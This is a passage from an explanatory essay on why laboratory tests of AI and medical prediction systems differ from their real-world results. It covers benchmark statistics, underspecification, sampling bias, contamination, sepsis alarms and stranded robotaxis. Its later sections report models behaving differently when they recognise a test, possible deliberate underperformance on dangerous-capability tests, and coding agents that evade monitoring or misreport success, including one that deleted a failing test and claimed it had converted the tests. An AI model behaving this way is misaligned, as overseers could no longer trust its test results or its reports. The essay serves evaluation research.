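| 40 clinics, 50 scans each | 4.0–6.0% | 3.6–6.4% | 0–11.2% |

With ten times as many scans, the naive interval shrinks to about a third of its width, while the intervals for the average and the prediction barely change. Spreading the original 2,000 scans over forty clinics narrows the interval for the average much more. It narrows the prediction interval only a little, because clinics differ just as much however many are tested.

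A prediction interval allows for unmodelled variables without anyone having to identify them. If the program fails more often at some clinics because of how technicians position patients, failure rates vary more between clinics and the interval widens. But this only works if the variable differs among the clinics in the test. If all ten are university hospitals with new equipment, the interval is of little use to a village practice.

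### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

Test questions for language models can resemble each other, just as scans do. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026), a study of programs that search for relevant documents, notes that queries from the same dataset are statistically dependent. It therefore uses a mixed model, a statistical method that estimates how much results vary between and within groups.

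NIST recommends a related method in its February 2026 report NIST AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. In it, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish two things that a score on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) might measure. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on exactly those questions. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all the possible questions from which the benchmark's questions were sampled.

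For example, suppose a model always gives the same answer to the same question, and gets 160 of a benchmark's 200 questions right. Its benchmark accuracy is 80%, with no uncertainty. If the 200 questions are a random sample of a larger set, its generalized accuracy, meaning its accuracy on that larger set, has a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 86%. Both figures are correct, but a company choosing a model to answer new questions needs the second one.

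The mixed model in the NIST report works by separating the ability of the language model from the difficulty of the question. A simple model of this kind is

$$\log\frac{P_{ij}}{1-P_{ij}} = a_i - d_j$$

where *P* is the probability that model *i* answers question *j* correctly, *a* is the model's ability and *d* is the question's difficulty. The analyst treats the difficulties as random draws from a bell curve, which is how the result can extend to questions outside the benchmark. Because many models answer the same questions, each model's answers help to estimate the difficulties that matter for the others.

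Keller and colleagues applied their method to 22 leading language models on three benchmarks. NIST's *New Report*, which announced the work, explains that some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In those pairs, one model was better on the benchmark's questions but might not be better on similar ones. The usual formula, which divides the standard deviation of the scores by the square root of the number of questions, gave intervals that were too wide for benchmark accuracy but valid for generalized accuracy. The mixed model gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but required further assumptions about the questions, which analysts can partly check.

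The method also divides the variation in results into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question. The models in NIST's example averaged about 83% on two tasks, one with word problems about small tables and the other with logical fallacies. On the table task, their answers to the same question were more consistent, but their results varied more between questions.

*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by Princeton researchers, describes testing 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five attempts at each task. It notes that two models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. One may always fail on the same tasks, which users can learn to avoid, while the other fails on different tasks each time. Evaluators can't distinguish the two from a single run.

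Generalized accuracy covers only questions similar to those in the benchmark. If the benchmark consists of polished exam questions and users type half-finished ones, the interval can be valid and still miss the accuracy users experience.

### Programs that tie on a test can differ in use

Training a program twice on the same data usually produces two different programs, because training starts from random numbers and takes the examples in random order. The two may score the same on every test the developer runs and still behave differently in deployment.

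*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many programs that do equally well on data like the training data. Its simplest example is an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of *β* − 1/*D*, where *β* is the number of people each patient infects per day and *D* is the number of days a patient stays infectious. The early case counts determine only this difference. The growth rate is 0.2 per day both with *β* = 0.4 and *D* = 5 and with *β* = 0.25 and *D* = 20. But in the standard model of an epidemic, about 15% of the population are infected at the peak in the first case and 48% in the second. More data from the early weeks wouldn't show which pair of values is right.

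This problem differs from the spurious correlation in the earlier example, where training favoured the type of machine over the sign in the lungs because the type of machine was the more accurate cue. If the two had been equally accurate, the data would have favoured neither, and chance might have decided which one the program used.

To look for underspecification in practice, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier that differed only in their random numbers. On ordinary photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The copies that did better on the ordinary photographs did not reliably do better on the pixelated ones.

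But the standard deviation was only 0.2 points on new photographs of objects in unusual settings. That level of pixelation is fairly extreme, and Taori and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that artificial changes are a good guide to natural ones.

The medical example is closer to real use. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a program that detects diabetic retinopathy, again differing only in random numbers, and tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies' scores varied more on these images than on the standard test. Small samples produce more variation, and there were only 287 images from the new camera against 3,712 in the standard test, but the difference was larger than the sample sizes would explain (p = 0.007). The researchers also compared two copies' predicted probabilities of disease with how often disease was present. These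 two copies were almost equally well calibrated on the familiar cameras but clearly differed on the new one.

Later studies of language models have had mixed results. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) gives an example in which two training runs both reached 60% accuracy but agreed on only 20% of their predictions. Two programs that are each right 60% of the time must both be right at least 20% of the time, so this is the least agreement possible and presumably an extreme case. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues trained 45 new language models, using nine new sets of random numbers for each of five model sizes, and identified some runs as outliers.

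In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the probabilities that separately trained models gave to the next word. Larger models grew more alike again late in training, but smaller ones did not. This suggests that underspecification may be a smaller problem for large models than D'Amour and colleagues' results imply. However, models converged faster and more reliably on common words than on rare ones. They may also agree less under unusual conditions, where a test has few cases and evaluators most need the models to agree.

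Tests can still be trustworthy despite underspecification, because evaluators can test the particular program that users receive. But the results may not hold after developers retrain it. For example, version 2 of the invented scan reader could tie with version 1 on the standard test but fail to match its good record at clinics with unusual cameras or old machines. The developers would need to test version 2 on scans from those clinics to find out.

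### A very large sample can be precisely wrong

The ten-clinic calculation is valid only if the clinics are a fair sample of those where the program will be used. If they aren't, collecting more data can make the estimate more misleading, because it narrows the interval without moving it closer to the true value.

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for the error of a sample average. If a population has *N* members and the sample contains *n* of them, then

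$$\text{sample average} - \text{true average} = r \times \sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}} \times \sigma$$

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the quantity in the population, and *r* is the correlation between a member's value and whether that member is in the sample. Random sampling keeps *r* extremely close to zero, but nothing keeps it there when people or hospitals choose whether to take part. The formula assumes only that the measurements are correct, because it is a rearrangement of the definition of the error.

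Using a large survey before the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated that *r* was about −0.005 for support for Donald Trump, meaning that his supporters were very slightly less likely to take part and report their support. Meng then considered a hypothetical survey of 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, with the same correlation. The second factor in the formula is √99, or about 10, and *σ* is about 0.5, so the survey would underestimate Trump's share by about 2.5 percentage points, although the usual margin of error would be about 0.06 points. A random sample of about 400 people would be equally accurate on average.

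To find this effective sample size, one can use the approximation

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{n}{N-n} \times \frac{1}{r^2}$$

The same thing could happen with medical scans. Suppose clinics take a million scans a year, and the invented scan reader would fail on 50,000 of them, or 5%. The clinics send about half of their scans to the developers, but some staff discard poor scans first. As a result, the developers receive 50% of the scans the program can read (475,000) and only 40% of those it can't (20,000). They calculate a failure rate of 4.04%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4.0% to 4.1%. The true rate is far outside this interval. The correlation *r* is only about −0.04, but it makes the 495,000 scans only as useful for estimating the failure rate as about 516 chosen at random.

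The figure of 420 independent scans in the ten-clinic example is also an effective sample size, but it accounts for the similarity between scans from the same clinic, not for any bias in which scans or clinics were included. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) similarly contrasts Meng's measure with the usual effective sample size, which reflects the extra variance from weighting a sample but ignores any remaining selection bias.

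In *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) checked three surveys against a rare outside benchmark, the official count of people who had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. A Facebook survey with about 250,000 responses a week overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points in May 2021, and its effective sample size in April was below 10. A government survey of about 75,000 people overestimated uptake by 14 points. An online panel of about 1,000 carefully recruited people was off by about 4 points, and its 95% confidence interval contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves.

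The problem has persisted in election surveys. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, applied Meng's method to a survey of 60,000 Americans around the 2024 election. For estimating Trump's vote share, the 4,222 respondents in Texas had an effective sample size of 19, and the 88 in Wyoming had one of 17. These figures are for the sample before weighting but after the organisers had matched it to the adult population on characteristics such as gender and race.

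In *Big data, big problems* (2021), Reinhart and Tibshirani, members of the research group behind the Facebook survey, reject the conclusion that the survey was nearly worthless. They argue that Meng's framework considers only how well a survey estimates a population average and doesn't account for measurement error. The Facebook survey's purpose was to compare places, times and groups. This is a fair point that also applies to AI. A biased collection of user reports might still show that failures doubled after an update, as long as the bias stayed the same. Relying on constant bias would be risky, though, because Bradley and colleagues found that the Facebook survey's bias grew between January and May. The survey's ranking of the states agreed poorly with the official ranking in March and much better in May.

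The objection about measurement also applies to the scan reader. If doctors make mistakes in the diagnoses used to check it, the estimated failure rate will be wrong even in a random sample, and someone who applied Meng's formula would wrongly attribute the error to how the scans were selected.

Developers can't calculate *r* from their sample alone, because it contains only scans that clinics chose to send. They also need some information about the scans that clinics didn't send. Reweighting can help if developers have recorded what made a clinic more likely to send a scan, but not if their model omits the deciding factor.

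### Nobody can say which test cases are new

The developers of the invented scan reader can make sure that their test cases are new by keeping some patients' scans out of the training data. But for a language model trained on much of the public web, the test questions may already be in the training data, perhaps with their answers.

Most outsiders cannot check whether a model's training data overlaps with its test data. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, examined 30 language models and found that developers had provided adequate information about the overlap for only nine. They had released the training data for four of these models, and had published overlap statistics and explained their method for the other five.

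Suppose a model answers 90% of a benchmark's questions correctly, and gets every question right that it has seen in training. If it has seen a share *s* of them, then its accuracy on the others is

$$\frac{0.9 - s}{1 - s}$$

This is 90% if it has seen none of the questions, 80% if it has seen half and 75% if it has seen 60%. Adding more questions from the same source doesn't narrow this range, so someone has to find out what *s* is.

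Even that may not be enough, because training data can partly overlap with test questions. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on language models, describes experiments in which training on altered or incomplete copies of test questions raised scores almost as much as training on clean data from the same field. A search for exact copies would miss such cases. More varied training data is also more likely to contain something close to any question a tester can think of.

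Researchers have tried to detect overlap between training and test data from the model's behaviour, for example by checking whether it assigns an unusually high probability to the exact wording of a test question. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) cites systematic evaluations in which such signals were often too weak to distinguish text in a modern model's training data from other text. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026), detection methods solved only 201 of 335 challenges, or 60%. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends treating a report of "no contamination detected" as dependent on the method and the tester's access, rather than as evidence that the training data is clean.

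Testers can also keep their questions secret. NIST (2026) has started a programme that tests volunteers' models on hidden data in a closed environment. This makes it much less likely that a model has trained on the exact questions, but the model may still have trained on similar ones.

A benchmark that includes questions resembling the training data may still give about the right estimate of risk. If half of users' questions resemble the training data, for example, half of the benchmark's questions can too. The estimate is too optimistic when the benchmark's questions resemble the training data more than users' questions do.

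### Does variety only reveal uncertainty that the laboratory hid?

Testing in varied clinics arguably reveals most of this uncertainty rather than causing it, since the clinics differed before anyone tested the invented scan reader in ten of them. If the developers had taken all 2,000 scans from one clinic and found a failure rate of 5%, they would have reported an interval of 4% to 6%, which is much narrower than 0 to 12%, but they would have known no more about the failure rate at the next clinic.

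The objection is right about testing. Someone who knew that clinics' true rates have a standard deviation of 3 points could use the single clinic's result to calculate a prediction interval of 0 to about 13%, slightly wider than the one from ten clinics. The developers with one clinic couldn't do this calculation, because a single clinic provides no information about how much clinics differ. Testing in more places has therefore reduced the uncertainty about a new clinic, even though the reported interval has become wider.

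Variety can add uncertainty that wasn't there before, so the objection doesn't always hold. If one clinic uses the program on one machine, and the developers have tested it on a random sample of that machine's scans, the interval of 4% to 6% leaves out very little of the uncertainty. The uncertainty grows when other clinics begin to use the program on other machines. A language model's test results are also hard to interpret, partly because its training data is so broad. The developers of a small medical program can compare every test scan with every training scan, but nobody outside the company can do the same for a language model with vast, undisclosed training data.

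Varied training data can also lower the failure rate while widening the range of estimates for a new site. Suppose an early version of the invented scan reader has an average failure rate of 8% across ten clinics, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point between clinics. Training it on more varied data then improves it a great deal at most clinics but little at those with unusual patients or machines. The average falls to 3%, but the standard deviation rises to 3 points. If each clinic has enough scans to make chance variation within it negligible, the prediction intervals for an eleventh clinic are as follows.

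| Version of the invented scan reader | Average failure rate | Standard deviation between clinics | Prediction interval for a new clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before varied training | 8% | 1 point | 5.6–10.4% |
| After varied training | 3% | 3 points | 0–10.1% |

Most clinics should prefer the new version, since it makes less than half as many mistakes on average. But the range of likely error rates at a new clinic is about twice as wide, and its upper end is almost the same. A hospital deciding how many radiologists it needs to check the program's work could plan more easily with the old version.

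The spread can instead shrink if the additional training data comes mainly from clinics where the program used to do worst. Their failure rates may then fall towards those of the others, lowering the average as well. A buyer can't tell from the average alone whether the spread grew or shrank, so the developers should also publish the failure rate at each clinic.

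## How far have laboratory results missed what happened in use?

When researchers test a finished program at a new site, it usually does somewhat worse than in its developers' own test, and occasionally much worse. The best figures come from radiology, where many groups have built programs that diagnose from scans and some have also tested them on scans from another hospital.

### Scan-reading programs at other hospitals

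Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, reviewed 83 studies covering 86 such programs. More than 80% of the programs did worse on outside data, and 24% did substantially worse, according to *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* gives the threshold for a substantial drop as 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a fall in AUC from 0.92 to 0.80 would count as substantial.

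Another review, *Radiology artificial intelligence*, found 109 studies that had tested a program at outside institutions and could compare inside and outside results for 77 of them. Performance was 6% lower outside on average, ranging from 4% better to 44% worse. At most 17 of the 77 programs (22%) lost more than 10%. This roughly agrees with Yu and colleagues' figure, although the two reviews probably cover some of the same studies.

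A hospital that knows only that the invented scan reader had an AUC of 0.92 in its developers' test should therefore expect a lower AUC in its own use, with perhaps a one-in-four chance that it will be below 0.82. This estimate is rough. Fewer than a third of the studies in the second review had any external test, and researchers who suspect that their program won't perform well elsewhere have little reason to run one. The external tests also used assembled datasets, often public ones, so the figures mostly describe the change from one laboratory to another. Performance may fall further in real use.

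More recent reviews of diagnostic programs in other fields show a smaller average drop but a very wide spread. *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus* covers programs that detect lupus, an autoimmune disease. Programs tested only internally detected 92% of patients with lupus on average, and those tested externally detected 90%. But the prediction interval for a new external study ran from 32% to 99%, partly because only nine studies had an external test. A hospital that bought such a program expecting 90% detection might find that it misses two thirds of patients with lupus.

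*Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* lists programs that detect Parkinson's disease. One that reads MRI scans was right 96.4% of the time on its original data and 98.2% of the time at a hospital in Jammu, India. The AUC of one that analyses voices fell from 0.98 to 0.78 on outside recordings. Another program had a balanced accuracy of about 82%, compared with 50% for guessing, but this fell to between 38% and 65% when researchers tested it on languages they had left out of the training data.

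Language seems the likely cause in that last case. Usually the cause is harder to identify. It could be a different machine, a different mix of patients, or a shortcut like the one the pneumonia programs learned from pooled hospital data.

Results can also improve for reasons that have little to do with the program. *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma*, a review of programs for an eye cancer, describes one whose AUC rose from 0.864 in its internal test to 0.931 on patients from the Mayo Clinic. The review suggests that growths may have turned cancerous at different rates in the two groups.

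### A sepsis alarm on the wards

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment is very important. Epic, a US company whose software stores many hospitals' patient records, sells a program that calculates a sepsis risk score from those records and can alert staff when the score is high. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the program before anyone outside the company published a large test of it.

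In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model's AUC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the program would have raised an alert in 6,971 stays, of which 843, or about one in eight, involved sepsis. It would have missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67%.

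The share of correct alerts was low partly because sepsis was rare, affecting only 7% of stays. Even if the program had caught 80% of the cases while raising the same number of false alerts, only a quarter of its alerts would have been correct. The missed cases are therefore better evidence than the false alerts that the program was weak.

Differences in how Epic and the researchers defined sepsis may explain some of the gap. A later Michigan study suggests that the timing of the predictions may also contribute. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) found that the program's AUC was 0.87 when they counted predictions from a patient's whole stay. It fell to 0.62 when they counted only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53, hardly better than guessing, when they counted only those made before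 a doctor had ordered a blood culture.

The likely explanation is that the records reflect what doctors already suspect. A doctor who fears sepsis orders tests and antibiotics, the orders enter the record, and the program's score goes up. An evaluator who includes these late scores without accounting for the doctor's suspicion gives the program credit for agreeing with the doctor. On the ward, an alert is useful mainly if it comes before anyone has thought of sepsis, and the program did worst in those cases.

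The health news site STAT reported in October 2022 that Epic had revised the program to rely less on antibiotic orders, changed its definition of when sepsis begins, and advised hospitals to train the program on their own data before using it. These changes address plausible causes of the gap. But once every hospital trains its own version, a test at Michigan reveals much less about the versions used elsewhere.

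### People between the model and the outcome

Testers often give a language model a complete description of a medical case and check whether it names the right condition. In real use, somebody who feels unwell has to decide what to mention and how to interpret the answer.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 people in the UK written scenarios describing somebody's symptoms and circumstances, and asked them to name possible conditions and choose what to do next, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned each participant to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

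When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. People without an assigned model did no worse at choosing a course of action and did better at identifying conditions, naming a relevant one in about 47% of cases.

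The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds of the conversations, well below 94.9%. The failures often happened because users had left out important symptoms. Even when a model did mention a relevant condition, many users left it out of their final answer, perhaps because the model had also listed several wrong ones. The two problems lowered accuracy by about the same amount.

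Small differences in wording could also change the model's advice. Two users described much the same symptoms of a bleed around the brain, but one received advice to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

Bean and colleagues also replaced the human participants with language models playing the patients. The simulated patients did better than the human participants, and their results only weakly predicted how the humans did. A developer who relied on simulated patients would have missed much of the problem.

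The participants were not ill, and someone with a frightening headache may describe it more carefully than someone reading about one. On the other hand, real patients don't get a written summary of their symptoms to work from. The three models also date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing information. Still, the study establishes that a model's score on complete case descriptions can be a very poor estimate of how well people do when they use it.

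### Work outside the written test

A high score on written questions can also exaggerate a risk. Language models do well on written biology tests, which has raised the concern that they could help untrained people make dangerous viruses. But making a virus also requires physical skills that written tests don't measure.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Over several weeks in the summer of 2025, the novices attempted tasks resembling steps in producing a virus from genetic material. The researchers randomly assigned them to two groups, one that could use language models and one that had only the internet. They decided in advance that the main measure of success would be completing the core sequence of tasks.

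Among participants with language models, 5.2% (about four people) completed the sequence, compared with 6.6% (about five people) of those with only the internet. With so few successes, the study can't rule out a real effect in either direction. By a rough calculation, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points worse with language models to about 6 points better.

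The individual tasks provide more information, because many more people completed at least one. The group with language models had a higher success rate on four of the five. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with language models and 55.3% without, though this too could be due to chance (p = 0.059). Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval, 0.74 to 2.62, includes everything from a moderate reduction in the success rate to more than doubling it. The researchers also chose this analysis after seeing the data, which makes it weaker evidence than the main result.

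The trial shows that language models didn't turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but not that the models were no help. Someone looking only at the written tests might have predicted that most novices would become competent. That prediction would presumably have failed because it left out practical skill, such as keeping cells free of contamination or noticing that a step has gone wrong. The result applies to novices using models from mid-2025, and could differ for newer models or people with some laboratory experience.

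Ordinary computer work may involve a similar gap. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's ability by how long the tasks it can complete would take a skilled person. Several well-known forecasts extrapolate from these measurements. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares such forecasts with data on how people at OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work, and finds that performance in real work falls far short of them. Between June and October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems could handle with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than the forecasts implied.

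Naam suggests that benchmarks favour tasks a computer can mark as right or wrong, and so leave out much of the messiness of real work. This is plausible, but his comparison doesn't separate this effect from forecasting error. Part of the gap he describes is between a forecast and what happened later, and a forecast can be wrong even if the test it was based on measured today's models perfectly.

### When a model recognises the test

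Unlike a scan reader, a language model sometimes recognises that it is being tested, and may behave differently as a result. This recognition is called evaluation awareness, whether or not the model states it. It is an unusual unmodelled variable because the test itself creates it. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* argues that evaluators can't validly draw conclusions about real behaviour from their tests unless they reduce evaluation awareness.

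Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that models behaved worse in a test than in real use. This is the opposite of the natural worry that a model will behave well when it detects that it is being checked and worse afterwards. They studied six OpenAI models working as agents, which carry out long tasks by using tools rather than only answering questions. In the test, an agent came across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and had to decide how to respond. The researchers compared each model's success in the test with its success in comparable situations from real use.

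All six models did worse in the test than in real use. The gaps ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to the news site Infobae, which also reports that the real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Gaps of this size could badly distort a risk estimate. If a model heeded 45% of warnings in a test but 75% in real use, an estimate based on the test would put its failure rate at 55% instead of 25%.

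Depending on the model, the reasoning included a statement that the model was being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. But recognising the test mattered less than guessing what it was for. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting prompt injection, compared with 46.1% overall.

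In a prompt injection attack, somebody plants instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page, to make it do something its user doesn't want. An agent that suspects such an attack should ignore the planted text, which could explain why a wrong guess did so much damage. Suppose an agent tidying up a project finds a note in one folder that says not to delete anything without approval. It will stop and ask if it thinks the warning is genuine. But if it thinks the note was planted to test its resistance to attacks, it may conclude that it should delete the folder.

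These figures alone don't prove that the guess caused the behaviour. The cases where models guessed correctly may have had clearer warnings, which would also have been easier to heed. Hsu and Arnesen therefore varied what they told the model about the test. Its success rate rose substantially when they told it the correct purpose and fell substantially when they told it a wrong one. Telling it only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. This is good evidence that a model's beliefs about a test's purpose can change the result.

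It is weaker evidence that such beliefs explain the whole gap between the test and real use. If all test attempts had succeeded at the same rate as those with the correct guess, the overall rate would have risen by about 15 points, less than half of the largest gap. The test cases also matched real ones only approximately. Evaluators tend to choose difficult warnings, while many warnings in everyday programming may be plain and easy to follow. In that case, models would do better in real use even without such beliefs.

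Still, the models with the largest gaps also stated a wrong purpose most often, as one would expect if wrong guesses caused at least part of the gap. Even so, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with better test scores tended to do better in real use. Six models are too few to establish this firmly, but the result suggests that a test can rank models fairly well even when it gets their failure rates wrong.

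Other experiments have found that models can behave better when they recognise a test, which is the effect people usually fear. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on the work of the testing organisation Apollo Research, Hobbhahn (2025) reports that models behaved harmfully in secret more often when researchers suppressed the models' awareness of being tested, and less often when researchers increased it. A test that the models recognised would therefore have made them look safer than they were.

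The two results are compatible if a model's behaviour depends on the purpose it attributes to the test. A model that infers that evaluators are looking for secret misbehaviour has a reason to avoid it, while one that infers they are looking for gullibility has a reason to ignore warnings. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* provides some support for this from Qwen3-32B, a model that anyone can download. The model complied with requests more often when its output described the situation as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it described a test of its limits. The difference was between 24 and 46 percentage points, depending on how the researchers had altered the model. An evaluator who measured only how often the model recognised a test would have missed this difference.

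Awareness is also hard to measure, because a model need not mention it. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that most of the downloadable models it examined almost never stated that they were in a test, and warns that anyone who monitors only what models write will miss awareness that the models act on but don't state. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, considers it possible that its models recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. The company adds that a model could deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities and so appear less capable than it is.

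More realistic tests can help, but they may not stay realistic. OpenAI notes that newer models are better at spotting made-up data, inconsistent responses from simulated tools, and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular behaviour. A test that one generation of models took for real work may therefore look artificial to the next. If evaluators reuse it, the results will change, and they could easily mistake this for a change in how the models behave in deployment. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that when tests continue real conversations instead of using artificial ones, the rate at which models think they are being tested is much closer to the rate in real use.

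### Many failures at once

A test treats cases one at a time, so it can also estimate the failure rate correctly and still miss the risk that many cases in use will fail together for the same reason.

Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that a power failure in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 cut off up to 130,000 customers. The failure also knocked out traffic lights at major intersections. Waymo, which Alphabet owns, runs driverless taxis in the city, and videos showed several of them stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

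Waymo had prepared its cars to treat an intersection with unlit traffic lights as a four-way stop, where every driver halts and then takes turns. But a car sometimes requests confirmation before it proceeds, and normally drives on once it receives advice. During the power failure, many cars simply stopped, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and Waymo did not at first explain why they stayed there so long.

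Waymo gave its explanation a few days later in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars crossed more than 7,000 intersections with no working traffic lights that Saturday, but because so many lights were out, they also sent an unusually large number of requests for confirmation in a short time. The requests backed up, answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmation procedure as a precaution when it began operating, and says the procedure had worked well in smaller power cuts. The company paused its service during the outage, then began updating the cars with information about power failures so they would need less help.

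Testing a single car at a single unlit intersection could not have revealed this problem, because it depended on how many other cars were requesting help at the same time. A car tested alone would have stopped, perhaps requested help, received an answer within moments and driven on.

The invented scan reader can show how abruptly such a problem can appear. Suppose that 200 clinics use it and that it passes doubtful scans to a central team of radiologists, who can check 300 an hour. Each clinic normally sends one scan an hour, so the team receives about 200. If the clinics' doubtful scans are independent of one another, the hourly total will vary with a standard deviation of about

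$$\sqrt{200} \approx 14$$

The team's limit of 300 is then about seven standard deviations above the average, so it should practically never fall behind.

Suppose that half of the clinics have the same make of scanner, and the manufacturer sends out an update that changes how the images look. The program then rates more scans as uncertain, and each of these 100 clinics starts to send six an hour. The team receives 700 scans an hour and falls behind by 400. After three hours, 1,200 scans are waiting, and a new one has to wait four hours for an answer. Even if the program has not misread any scans and the radiologists are as accurate as ever, the delay puts patients at risk. The staff had planned for independent requests, but the update caused many clinics to send more at the same time.

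Something similar happened to the sepsis alarm when COVID-19 arrived. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted its alerts at 24 US hospitals in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic*. Alerts per day rose by 43% although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients, so alerts per patient more than doubled, just as staff had less time to deal with them. Some of the extra alerts may well have been justified, since COVID-19 can cause sepsis.

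Waymo's account is limited evidence because the company was describing its own failure and did not publish the number of requests or how many cars got stuck. It gives a figure of 7,000 crossings but no total to compare it with, so readers cannot calculate a failure rate. The account does explain how the failure happened, and the same mechanism applies to other systems. If many copies of a program share the same software, supplier or team of human helpers, one disturbance can affect all of them at once.

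### Errors in both directions

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that reliable testing before release has become harder. Models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. The sepsis alarm and the medical chatbots support the broader concern that systems do worse in use than in tests.

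But some errors go the other way. OpenAI's agents looked more careless in tests than they were in comparable real work, and written biology tests could lead someone to expect far more from novices using a chatbot than the laboratory trial found. Evaluators therefore can't apply one standard correction to every laboratory result. For example, doubling every measured failure rate to be safe would have made an evaluator too pessimistic about those agents and still unprepared for a queue of stranded taxis.

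The striking cases are also a poor guide to the usual size of the gap, because they aren't a random sample. Reporters write about driverless cars that block a street rather than trips without incident. Researchers have more reason to examine a program that doctors complain about, and journal editors may find a large discrepancy more interesting than a small one.

This kind of selection can create an apparent gap when there is none on average. Suppose the invented scan reader is used at 100 clinics, and its average failure rate across them matches the developers' test prediction. Individual clinics' rates vary around that average with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If only the five worst clinics publish their results, the published failure rates will average about 4 percentage points above the prediction, even if all five reports are accurate.

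Reviews such as Yu and colleagues' are better for estimating how common large gaps are, because they count the programs that did well along with those that did badly. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) took a similar approach and measured how often AI programming agents misbehaved in 8,600 real sessions. In about 2% of the sessions an agent seriously misrepresented its success, and in about 2% it seriously evaded monitoring. One agent deleted a test that it couldn't get to work, then reported that it had converted the set of tests.

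That anecdote alone doesn't show how often such agents deceive people. A rate of 2% would amount to about 20 cases in every thousand sessions, which is far from constant but still a lot for a company that runs thousands a day. The sessions came from a public dataset and from the traffic of Transluce, the organisation that did the study, so they aren't a random sample of all programming sessions. But Zhang counted the uneventful sessions too, which makes the result far more useful for estimating risk than a collection of the worst ones would be.

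## How can evaluators find the variables their tests leave out?

No standard correction fits every laboratory result, so evaluators have to find out which variables differ between a particular test and a particular use. They can list some in advance by asking people who know the work. To find others, they have to examine what the system did or watch people use it in ways the evaluators didn't expect.

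### Asking the people who do the work

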